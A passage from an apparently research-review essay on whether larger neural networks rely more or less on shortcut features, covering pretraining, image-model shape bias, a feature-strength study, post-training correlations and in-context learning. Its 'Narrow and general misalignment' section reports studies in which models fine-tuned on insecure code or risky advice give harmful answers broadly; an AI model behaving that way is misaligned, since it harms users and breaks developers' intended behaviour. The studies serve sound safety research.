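Suppose 2.5% of examples contradict the shortcut, and the network's margin is −1 on these counterexamples and 1 on the other examples. The counterexamples then make up about 10% of the total loss. If the outputs become five times as large, the counterexamples' share rises to about 95%, so training concentrates on them. Barsbey and colleagues found that the largest share of the loss that counterexamples reached during training correlated strongly with the network's final accuracy on test data without the shortcut. This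 supports the explanation, but some other effect of the learning rate could also explain both the loss share and the accuracy.

The effect matters for any comparison between network sizes, because the highest stable learning rate depends on a network's width, depth and starting weights. If researchers choose a new rate for each size, a change in reliance on the shortcut may come from the rate rather than the size. Keeping the rate fixed does not solve this, since it may be close to the limit for one network and far below it for another. Pham and colleagues used one rate within each series of sizes, so their flat results could combine an effect of size with an opposite effect of the rate.

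Hermann and colleagues also used one learning rate for all depths, but they trained with squared error, which does not produce the same exponential imbalance between right and wrong answers. The mechanism Barsbey and colleagues propose is therefore less likely to explain why bias rose with depth, though the learning rate could affect bias in other ways. A better test would be to train networks of each size at a range of learning rates, up to the point where training becomes unstable, and check whether the larger network relies more on the shortcut across the whole range.

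## What pretraining at larger scale makes easier

A fine-tuned language model reads both features from activations shaped by pretraining, so the strengths a_s and a_t in the two-feature model depend on what the language model learned from its pretraining text. In a network trained from scratch, researchers can set these strengths in the input. Predicting the next word often requires knowing whether a subject is singular or what tense a verb has, so pretraining makes such properties easier to read. It may also strengthen shortcuts, such as whether a particular word occurs, but a model with little pretraining can already read those easily, so they probably have less room to improve. If the intended feature gains more than the shortcut, the ease gap moves towards zero before fine-tuning begins.

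One study of pretraining mainly varied the amount of text, and another varied the number of parameters, which helps separate the effects of data from those of model size.

### Preferring a feature takes more text than representing it

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the published RoBERTa-base, whose training text they estimate at about 30 billion words.

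They fine-tuned every model on 20 ambiguous tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. One linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", as in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not "Cats who are eating mice purr". One surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the". The two features always agree in training and always disagree in the test sentences, which come from different templates. The *linguistic bias score* is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature on those test sentences, so it is 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic feature and −1 for one that always follows the surface feature.

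Warstadt and colleagues first checked that the models could learn each feature alone. Almost all scored near the maximum. The exceptions, pretrained on fewer than 100 million words, did poorly at detecting adjectives and one grammatical construction. The researchers excluded the runs that failed this check.

On fully ambiguous data, only RoBERTa-base regularly followed the linguistic feature, and even it often followed the surface one. The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training examples with sentences in which the two features disagreed, labelled according to the linguistic feature. Unlike the counterexamples of Lovering and colleagues, these included sentences with only the linguistic feature as well as sentences with only the surface one.

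| Pretraining text | Parameters | Share of disagreeing examples at which the linguistic feature takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 45 million | not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million words | 125 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | 125 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | 125 million | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | 125 million | partly at 0% |

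All the models trained on at least 10 million words have the same depth, width and number of parameters, so the change in results between 10 million and 1 billion words can't come from model size. The 1-million-word models are smaller and were trained on less text, and either difference could explain their weaker result. The step to RoBERTa-base is also harder to interpret, because its training text included news, web pages and stories as well as the Wikipedia articles and books used to train the other models.

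The preference also depended on the shortcut. The models strongly preferred to classify by whether a sentence was in title case, but most of them ignored sentence length even without disagreeing examples. Length may be harder to learn than title case because a model has to count words to use it. When the shortcut was the word "the", only RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic feature without disagreeing examples.

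Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining strengthens the linguistic bias mainly by teaching models which features matter, and much less by teaching them to extract those features. Their tests of single features only partly support this, because scores near the maximum can hide differences in extractability, and the researchers did not measure description length. The growing preference for linguistic features could therefore come from a narrowing gap in how easy the two features are to extract, or from a learned preference that would remain if both were equally easy. Both explanations are consistent with a model needing fewer examples in which the features disagree.

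### Features that only wider models keep

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, held the pretraining text fixed and varied the number of parameters. They begin with a common formula for a language model's loss:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. With unlimited data, the last term goes to zero, but A/N^α remains. If the formula holds in that limit, a larger model learns some things that a small model never will, however long the small one trains.

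To find out which part, Huang and colleagues analysed a small linear network that learns many tasks at once. Task k makes up a share π_k of the data. Its signal is spread over several directions in the input, and direction j has strength λ_kj. The *utility* of a direction is

u_kj = π_k λ_kj

They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N directions with the highest utility and drops the rest.

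Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and has directions of strength 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with utilities of 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09. A rare task makes up the other 10% and has four directions of strength 0.25, each with a utility of 0.025. A network of width 3 keeps the whole common task and none of the rare one, a network of width 5 also keeps half of the rare task, and a network of width 7 keeps everything. If the rare task had all its signal in one direction, that direction would have a utility of 0.1, and the network of width 3 would keep it instead of the common task's weakest direction. A small model can therefore lack a feature because the feature is rare, complex, or somewhat rare and somewhat complex.

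Small networks also lose rare features during training. In a network with a single unit, the unit's alignment with a rare task shrinks by a factor of about e^(−2ηG) over G training steps on a common task, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 steps between rare examples, about 14% of the alignment remains by the next rare example. A wider network can fit the common tasks almost completely, after which their gradients become too weak to overwrite the rare feature.

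Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then giving the network all the missed examples in one batch, so that the total number of examples stayed the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept what they had learned and added to it.

They then pretrained language models of the OLMo family, with nominal sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens from the same collection of text. The models differ mainly in width, from 64 to 4,096 values per token. The researchers mixed two artificial tasks into the text, using 100 random tokens to stand for the numbers 0 to 99. One task was to pick the token for the smaller of two numbers, and the other was to give the token for their sum modulo 100. The researchers held back half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing,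 so memorizing the training pairs was not enough.

The larger models learned both tasks at frequencies too low for the smaller ones, and only larger models at the higher frequencies generalized on addition. Huang and colleagues also found the features needed for each task more clearly in the larger models' activations. The gradient from ordinary text overlapped with the direction needed for the comparison task in the 20-million-parameter model (cosine similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09), but the overlap averaged almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model.

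This is good evidence that width by itself lets a model keep rare features. The evidence about complexity is weaker, because Huang and colleagues varied complexity only in the small linear networks. They tested only frequency in the language models, and they say that the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. They also note that including more examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model.

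None of these tasks had a shortcut that predicted the same labels, so the study is relevant to the ease gap at the start of fine-tuning but doesn't show which of two redundant features a model would adopt. A large model can also use its extra capacity to learn shortcuts. For example, a subtle habit of the people who label the data might be too rare or complex for a small model to pick up but not for a large one.

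### Do larger models prefer simpler solutions?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues' main claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) is that different networks come to represent data in similar ways as they grow and improve. One of the three reasons they propose is that networks favour simple fits to their data, and "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". A large model can fit the same data in many more ways than a small one, and they expect this bias to steer it to the simplest, a tendency that would work against the intended feature.

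Their experiments measured similarity rather than simplicity, so they don't test this directly. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also represented captions more similarly to how image models represent the matching pictures. Huh and colleagues offer two other explanations for these results. Larger models may get closer to the same best solution, and training on more tasks leaves fewer solutions that work for all of them.

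The similarity is also modest. The similarity score between language and image models rose with model quality but reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or poor alignment. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) calls the alignment between models "rather weak empirically". According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is still no consensus on what the representations converge to, and different measures of similarity give inconsistent results.

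The implications of the simplicity hypothesis depend on the data. In broad pretraining, a shortcut that works for one kind of text will fail for another, so the simplest solution that fits everything may need the complex feature. On a small, ambiguous fine-tuning set, the simplest solution is the shortcut. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts may be useful in single-purpose systems, and report that CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, became less aligned with language models after fine-tuning on ImageNet classification.

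For a complex intended feature and a simple spurious one, the two accounts make the following predictions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Huh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Small pretrained model | has the shortcut; may lack the intended feature | may have either, since small models find varied solutions |
| Large pretrained model | has both, if the text contains the intended feature often enough | has the intended feature if the broad training data require it |
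| Ease gap as size grows | narrows while the intended feature is still emerging | no direct prediction |
| Choice after ambiguous training | no direct prediction; a narrower gap should help the intended feature | the shortcut, more strongly in larger models |

Both accounts can be right, because one concerns which solutions a model has the capacity to learn and the other concerns which of those it ends up learning. A larger model could start fine-tuning with a smaller difference in how easy the intended and spurious features are to learn, and still favor the easier one more strongly than a smaller model would.

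Each account fits some of the earlier results. Li and Kim found that grammaticality is easier to read from larger models, and Pham and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks made fewer errors on the rare groups in Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Both findings fit the idea that models learn complex features as they get larger. Hermann and colleagues give the simplicity hypothesis some support, since their deeper networks relied more on a highly available shortcut. But they trained their networks from scratch and found no trend with width, which Huang and colleagues varied.

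### The order in which models learn

If larger models learned complex skills before simple ones, the ease gap could change sign as models grew. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed ten language models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters through up to the first trillion tokens of pretraining. They tested about 20 saved versions of each model on 91 small tasks and recorded when each model's accuracy on a task first passed a fixed threshold.

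All ten models learned the skills in a similar order. Copying came first, followed by simple operations on text, finding facts in a passage and working out what pronouns refer to. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last. At a threshold of 80% accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 across all 45 pairs and was never below 0.64.

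Size seems to affect the order somewhat. The order for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 correlated more strongly with that of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia (0.92), a model of similar size from another family, than with that of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 (0.72). The lowest correlation was between the smallest and largest models in the study, the 410-million-parameter Pythia and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study included few models and the families also differ in their text and training.

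Much of the agreement also depends on the fixed threshold. The correlations fell substantially when Liu and colleagues instead measured how early a model reached a certain fraction of its own best accuracy. They suggest that a weak model can come close to its low maximum accuracy early without being competent at the task. Even with the fixed threshold, two models could both learn copying before arithmetic and have very different ease gaps between them. The agreement makes it less likely that size alone reverses the order of a very simple and a very complex feature, but it does not show how wide the gap between them is.

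### Shape and texture in large image models

Image classifiers have a similar ambiguity in their ordinary training data. In a photograph, the outline of an elephant and the texture of its skin usually occur together, so a model can learn to recognize elephants by either. Geirhos and colleagues built a set of conflict inputs to find out which one a model follows. They used a technique called style transfer to give the shape of one object the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of a clock. A model's *shape bias* is

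n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of images it classifies by shape and n_t the number it classifies by texture.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports a shape bias of 96% for people, 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and about 60% for a large version of CLIP. Vision-language models ranged from about 53% to 74% when they answered questions about the images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes an image model more than five times the size of the largest earlier dense vision transformer, and reports that its shape and texture bias matched human perception better than that of any earlier model.

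These figures suggest that larger image models rely less on texture, but the models also differ in their training images, training objective and architecture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that shape bias, as a ratio, can hide how well a model recognizes either cue. A model that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise without any gain in recognizing shape. For example, if a model's accuracy on shape stayed at 10% while its accuracy on texture fell from 30% to 7%, its shape bias would rise from 25% to 59%.

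Kim and colleagues also found that the two cues are not equally recognizable. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. People also had trouble with the textures. Agreement between participants, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Tests that use these images therefore compare two features without first matching their difficulty.

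Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three further objections to the test:

- The "texture" in the images also carries colour and pieces of outline.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does.
- People in the original study answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

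Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They blurred away texture, removed colour, or disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid of tiles and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the object's overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the shapes of its parts. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was weakened and 83% with the 3 × 3 shuffle, but only 28% with the 6 × 6 shuffle, where people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

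The changes to the images were not equally strong, which weakens the comparison. By the researchers' own measures, the texture filter left about half of the texture signal, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape signal. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore be due to this imbalance.

A suppression test also measures something different from a conflict test. In the two-feature linear model, removing the stronger shortcut would not lower accuracy at all, so a suppression test would show no reliance on it, even though it decides every conflict input. Burgert and colleagues show that an ImageNet network can classify images without much of the texture signal, but the network could still follow texture on some conflict inputs.

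These results also show that differences between image models of different sizes can come from the training recipe rather than from size. With a modern recipe, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy under the fine shuffle instead of 28%, with no change in architecture or number of parameters. ConvNeXtV2, a newer architecture, kept 65%.

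## Fine-tuning language models of different sizes on ambiguous data

To predict which feature in a pair a fine-tuned model will follow, researchers need results from many pairs. Lovering and colleagues had only 20. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used 663 in a study published in August 2026.

### Contests between 37 text features

Each feature in the study is a property of a short passage and has two values. Some are mechanical, such as whether the spelling is ordinary or leetspeak, which replaces certain letters with digits. Others concern style (formal or casual) or content (accurate or containing a false claim). Several are marks planted in the text, such as one random string of characters.

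For each pair of features, the researchers made four kinds of passage. For language and code, these were Spanish code, English prose, Spanish prose and English code. They fine-tuned a classifier only on Spanish code, labeled X, and English prose, labeled Y. These data are fully ambiguous because either feature predicts the label. The other two kinds of passage are conflict inputs, for which the two features predict different labels. On these, the fine-tuned model classified passages by language.

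The researchers could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs of the 37 features. They trained on each pair in both arrangements (for example, also on English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Another language model wrote most of the passages, using the same pool of topics for both classes so that topic would not reveal the label. A third model checked that each passage had the right features.

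The researchers compared three kinds of classifier. The first was the language model itself, with all its weights fine-tuned to answer X or Y after reading the passage. The other two were linear probes on the model's activations, one using activations averaged over the passage and the other using those at the last token of the prompt.

### One number for each feature

If a classifier gives probability p to the label that feature A implies, its log-odds towards A are ln(p/(1 − p)), measured in *nats*. The value is 0 when the classifier is undecided, about 3 at a probability of 95% and about 7 at 99.9%. The researchers averaged the log-odds over the two kinds of conflict input to get d(A, B), which is positive when the classifier follows A and negative when it follows B. They then looked for one number per feature, its *feature strength* s, such that

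d(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

and fitted these numbers to all the contests by least squares. Chess ratings work in a similar way. If A beats B by 5 nats and B beats C by 3, the formula predicts that A will beat C by 8. Adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction, so only the differences mean anything.

To test the formula, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths on the rest and predicted the missing result. They predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The formula relies on A beating C whenever A beats B and B beats C, which happened in 98.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 99.7% for probes. Passage length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner no better than about chance.

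Each feature in the left-out pairs also appears in dozens of the pairs used for the fit. The test therefore shows that strengths predict the results of new pairings of known features, but not how strong a new feature will be. Because a strength only summarizes results, explaining them requires a separate measurement, such as description length or the size of a feature's effect on the activations.

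The researchers made the second of these measurements, calculating for each feature how far the model's average activation moves between the feature's two values. The distances predicted probe strengths well, as the two-feature linear model would suggest with these distances in place of a_s and a_t.

Activation difference predicted fine-tuning strength less well. The rank correlation between them was 0.63 when the researchers averaged activations over the passage and 0.85 when they used the last token of the prompt. Planted marks in particular were much stronger under fine-tuning than their activations suggested, possibly because a single odd word hardly changes the average activation of a whole passage, but a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to it.

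The rank correlation between probe strengths and fine-tuning strengths was also only 0.63. It was 0.87 on an earlier list of 21 features, and much of the disagreement comes from features added later, mainly planted marks and safety-relevant features. A study that compares model sizes using only probes could therefore miss a change in what models learn from fine-tuning.

### Which features win

Leetspeak and the language a passage is written in, both visible throughout the text, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. So a classifier trained to detect dishonest text will probably learn to detect emotion if the lies in its training data are also more emotional than the true statements.

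The model favoured the same features when the researchers trained it to respond differently to each class, for example cheerfully to one and gloomily to the other. The same happened with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. These tests mostly used feature pairs with clearly different strengths, where results are most likely to agree.

A single strength number per feature does not always predict which feature a model will learn. The model learned mood when it trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when it trained on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones. The strength formula predicts the same feature in both cases. Such reversals were rare and occurred almost entirely under fine-tuning, usually when the two features overlapped in the activations, but the researchers could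 not find a rule that predicted them.

### Helping the weaker feature

Suppose the designers want the classifier to learn the weaker of two features. The researchers tried several ways to help it.

Adding an instruction to classify by one feature, such as how many specific numbers a passage contains, and to ignore everything else shifted the fine-tuned model's answers towards that feature in most of the 1,326 conditions. Probe results hardly changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it. The instruction seems to have changed the model's answers more than its representation of the text.

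The researchers tested the effect of making a feature more intense, in one case by making every sentence of the lying passages blatantly false. Across the 380 pairs that they could grade, greater intensity moved fine-tuned models towards the losing feature by about 3.7 nats on average. It moved probes by only 0.22 nats and reversed one of 663 probe contests. In fine-tuning, it reversed 58% of near-ties but no clear losses. For example, a passage claiming that an emperor had installed clockwork engines under the Atlantic to drive the tides still got the label for "not emotional".

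The researchers report that the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the data. Lovering and colleagues varied the share within a training set of fixed size, which also changed the number, so their results cannot distinguish the two. If the number matters rather than the share, a study that fine-tunes a larger model on more data with the same share of counterexamples also gives that model more evidence against the shortcut.

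If code is the intended feature and Spanish is the shortcut, a third kind of passage added to the training data could be English code labelled X. "Spanish" then no longer fits every label, but "Spanish or code" still does, so only the fourth kind, Spanish prose, can show whether the model has learned to use code alone. Adding the third kind moved nearly every pair of features towards the intended one, by 10 to 20 nats, and the model got the fourth kind right in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature, or odds of about 330,000 to 1. Most failures involved safety-relevant features such as lying, and the extra passages made hardly any difference when the shortcut was leetspeak.

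### What happens to strengths in larger models

The researchers repeated 100 of the pairs, covering all 37 features, on four other models. The table gives the rank correlation of each model's results with those of Qwen3-1.7B.

| Model | Probes | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.87 |

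For probes, the order of the features from easiest to hardest to learn is almost the same in a model 19 times larger. For fine-tuning the order is also similar, though less so at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion. That decline may not be real, because the uncertainty intervals are wide and retraining on the same data sometimes changes which of two closely matched features the model favors, so even two fine-tuning runs on the same model would not give exactly the same order.

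The gap between features can change across models even when their ranking stays the same. In the hypothetical example below, three features have the same order in every model, so every rank correlation is exactly 1.

| Model | Strongest feature | Middle feature | Weakest feature | Gap, strongest to weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14 | 9 | 0 | 14 nats |
| Larger, gap halved | 7 | 4.5 | 0 | 7 nats |
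| Larger, gap doubled | 28 | 18 | 0 | 28 nats |

If the 12.7-nat limit held at every size, the second model would learn the weakest feature when a third kind of passage was added, but the first and third models would not. The rank correlation does not reflect this large practical difference.

Comparing the gaps directly across model sizes can be misleading, because log-odds depend on how confident a classifier is as well as on which feature it follows. If a larger model gave the same answers as a smaller one but with more extreme probabilities, all its gaps would be larger, even though it followed the shortcut on the same inputs. The comparison should therefore also report the share of conflict inputs on which each model follows each feature.

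The study's best evidence that feature strengths change with model size comes from Qwen3.6-27B, on which the researchers repeated the contests involving safety-relevant features. Under fine-tuning, all of these features were stronger than in Qwen3-1.7B. Harmfulness gained a lot, but the others gained less, so lying remained weak. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also worked well at this size, even for lying. Probe results differed less between the two models.

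We would expect this result if larger models narrow the gap for complex features, but Qwen3.6 is also a later generation than Qwen3. Its developers may have changed the training text and methods as well as the size, and any of these changes could have made harmfulness easier to learn. Repeating the contests on Qwen3-32B and reporting the strengths themselves would be a cleaner test.

The researchers have doubts about the study's rigour. AI agents did most of the work, following a human's experimental designs. The researchers read the agents' reports, ran an automated reviewer and spot-checked that the code reproduced the main numbers, but they did not review the code in detail. The person who wrote up the study thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. Their biggest worry is how the agents generated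 the passages. The main result, that one number per feature predicts most contests, is based on hundreds of pairs and would hold despite many small errors. The 27B comparison is based on much less evidence.

### The same fine-tuning data at several sizes

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on a mixture of datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is about the accidental correlations in such mixtures. The work mainly used Tülu 3, a family of assistants built on Llama 3.1. Tülu 3's developers have released all the data they trained it on.

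In one of the model's mathematics datasets, 23% of the questions contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. About 65% of the answers in that dataset use a Python library called SymPy. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model's use of SymPy rose by 50%. The model could not run the library, so it sometimes made up the results, and its accuracy fell.

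This suggests a simple measure of reliance on a shortcut. The researchers insert the triggering feature into a set of prompts and calculate how much more often the unwanted behaviour occurs. They did this for three triggers on Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which share the same supervised fine-tuning data:

- Questions in Malay or Indonesian made the answers shorter.
- The phrase "Write a Python function" made the model leave out its usual introductory sentence.
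- A character's backstory in a mathematics question led to a particular format for the solution.

Models of all three sizes learned the correlations to a significant degree. The smallest model overfitted to them most consistently, but the researchers saw no obvious pattern among the larger two. They conclude that size has no massive effect on whether a model learns such features.

Three triggers at three sizes are too few to rule out a moderate trend. The mixture is also not fully ambiguous, since other datasets in it contain, for example, Python requests with ordinary introductions. The measure records only how strongly the trigger changes behaviour, not how hard the intended rule was to learn at each size, so the difference in how easily models learn the trigger and the rule could have narrowed without changing the results much.

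In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) controlled the correlation more tightly. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on about 21,600 facts from Wikipedia, such as which country Paris is in. Each kind of fact always appeared with the same sequence of parts of speech, so sentences about countries had one grammatical template and sentences about genres had another. Because the wording was neutral, the template was a shortcut to the kind of answer required. For the conflict inputs, they put facts about one subject into a template used for another. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models.

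| Parameters | Usual template | Template from another subject | Drop | Reworded, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

Accuracy on reworded questions rose steadily with model size, but the drop in accuracy caused by a mismatched template was about as large at 13 billion parameters as at 1 billion. Testing only reworded questions would therefore have given the false impression that larger models rely less on the template.

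A third comparison, with smaller models, gave a similar result. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, pretrained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on invented biographies, in which a person's surname predicted attributes such as birthplace with a probability the researchers set. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about people they had seen and to say "I don't know" about others. As the correlation grew stronger, the models recalled fewer facts and said "I don't know" less often about people they had not seen. Larger models did no better. All the text was artificial, so larger models could not have gained the broad knowledge that, in ordinary pretraining, might make an intended feature easier to learn.

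In these three studies, larger models still relied on a simple shortcut when the fine-tuning data contained it. This is compatible with the harmfulness feature's gains in Qwen3.6-27B, because a complex feature can become stronger with size and still be weaker than a feature as conspicuous as a fixed template.

### Narrow and general misalignment

Other research compares how easily a model learns two behaviors, without probing for either. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. The training data are ambiguous because they fit both "write insecure code" and "behave harmfully in general". The unrelated questions are the conflict inputs. Turner and colleagues (2025) later produced the effect with other narrow datasets, including bad medical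 advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues have since argued, based on measures of efficiency and stability, that models adopt the general solution because it is easier to reach than the narrow one. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights lowers the training loss a lot, and stable if disturbing the weights does little damage. These measures apply to the solutions themselves, so they don't require choosing a probe, a layer or feature labels.

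Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules. No run fitted the training data as well as the others while behaving much better on other questions. This is consistent with the claim that the narrow solution is hard to reach by ordinary training. But all the runs started from the same model and used the same data, so they may have covered only a small part of the possible solutions.

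"General misalignment" may also not be a single feature. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between each test question and the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to more distant questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The misalignment thus spreads mostly to questions that the original model represents as similar to the training data.

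Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average, so a narrow dataset's format helps determine how easily the general behaviour emerges. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the activation directions associated with misalignment were similar for training on medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Measurements of how easily a model learns the general solution may therefore hold for only one kind of data.

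Surface properties can also distort measurements of ease in the other direction. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B returned to good behaviour after only 40 examples of safe financial advice and then resisted a second round of harmful training. This made good behaviour seem very easy to learn, but the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, harmful training worked again.

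In the largest comparison of sizes, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, and trained copies on secure code as a control. They scored how the models completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The gap in scores between the insecure and secure versions grew with size (a correlation of 0.67). Only two open models had a significant gap in both of two training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. With reckless medical advice as the training data, the correlation was 0.90.

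This evidence suggests that larger models are more likely to adopt the general solution, which is worrying. However, the correlation depends heavily on a few very large models, and the models come from different families and were trained with different learning rates. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier comparison of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which larger models were less misaligned, although that trend was not statistically significant.

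Models that were better aligned before fine-tuning lost more of their alignment, even after controlling for size (a partial correlation of −0.60). One possible reason comes from an assumption in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) that the parts of the fine-tuning data that are most surprising to the original model produce the largest gradients. Safety training makes harmful behaviour surprising to a model, while the coding part of the task is less surprising to a model that can already program. If this is right, the solution a model adopts depends partly on how it was trained to behave before fine-tuning, which can vary independently of size.

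The order of learning complicates the claim that the general solution is easier, since one might expect an easier solution to appear first. In the code experiments, models had on average reached 93% of their final performance on the narrow task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. However, the task score cannot distinguish the two solutions, because a model that is becoming harmful in general would also write insecure code. Misalignment also counted as detectable only once it was statistically significant, so a small early shift would be missed. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, at about 39% of task progress.

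## Choosing between features from examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn a rule without fine-tuning, through *in-context learning*. The user puts a few labelled examples and a new input in the prompt, and the model predicts the missing label. The weights don't change, so no gradient updates favour the easier feature. If the examples fit two rules, the rule the model uses depends on what its earlier training made easy and on how the prompt presents the examples.

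Ease is harder to measure when a model learns from examples in its prompt. Description length counts the labels that a probe or a fine-tuned network needs, but prompting trains neither. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) note that extending extractability to this setting is not straightforward. A researcher could try online coding with the prompted model in place of the probe, but the total would also depend on what the model already associates with the label words, and a prompt holds far fewer examples than a training set. Si and colleagues instead measured which feature the model used.

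### Sixteen examples that fit two rules

The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Each prompt had 16 examples labeled 1 or 0, and either of two features predicted every label. In one case, positive film reviews were labeled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the rule could be about sentiment or topic. They then tested the models on 1,200 inputs where the two features conflicted, such as positive restaurant reviews.

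When the choice was between a review's sentiment and whether it ended in an exclamation mark or a full stop, davinci followed sentiment on 98.3% of conflict inputs and text-davinci-002 on 99.1%. The last character is a much simpler property than sentiment, so the models did not choose the simplest rule. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognizing familiar tasks, and sentiment classification is a very familiar one.

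The preference for the standard task was not universal. The table gives the share of conflict inputs on which each model followed the feature that the dataset's labels normally record, averaged over several alternative features such as length, capital letters and word overlap. A score of 50% means no preference.

| Standard feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 89.3% | 97.3% |
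| Whether one sentence follows from another | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Answer to a yes/no question about a passage | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 45.8% | 45.9% |

On the two tasks with paired texts, the base model usually followed a surface feature, while the instruction-tuned model, text-davinci-002, followed the standard one. Instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks, but the two models' pretraining data also differed. The study does not compare model sizes, because smaller models often did no better than chance on the harder tasks.

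The researchers then tried to steer the models towards the alternative feature. For text-davinci-002 on reviews, how well this worked depended a lot on the feature.

| Prompt | Follows topic | Follows final punctuation |
|---|---|---|
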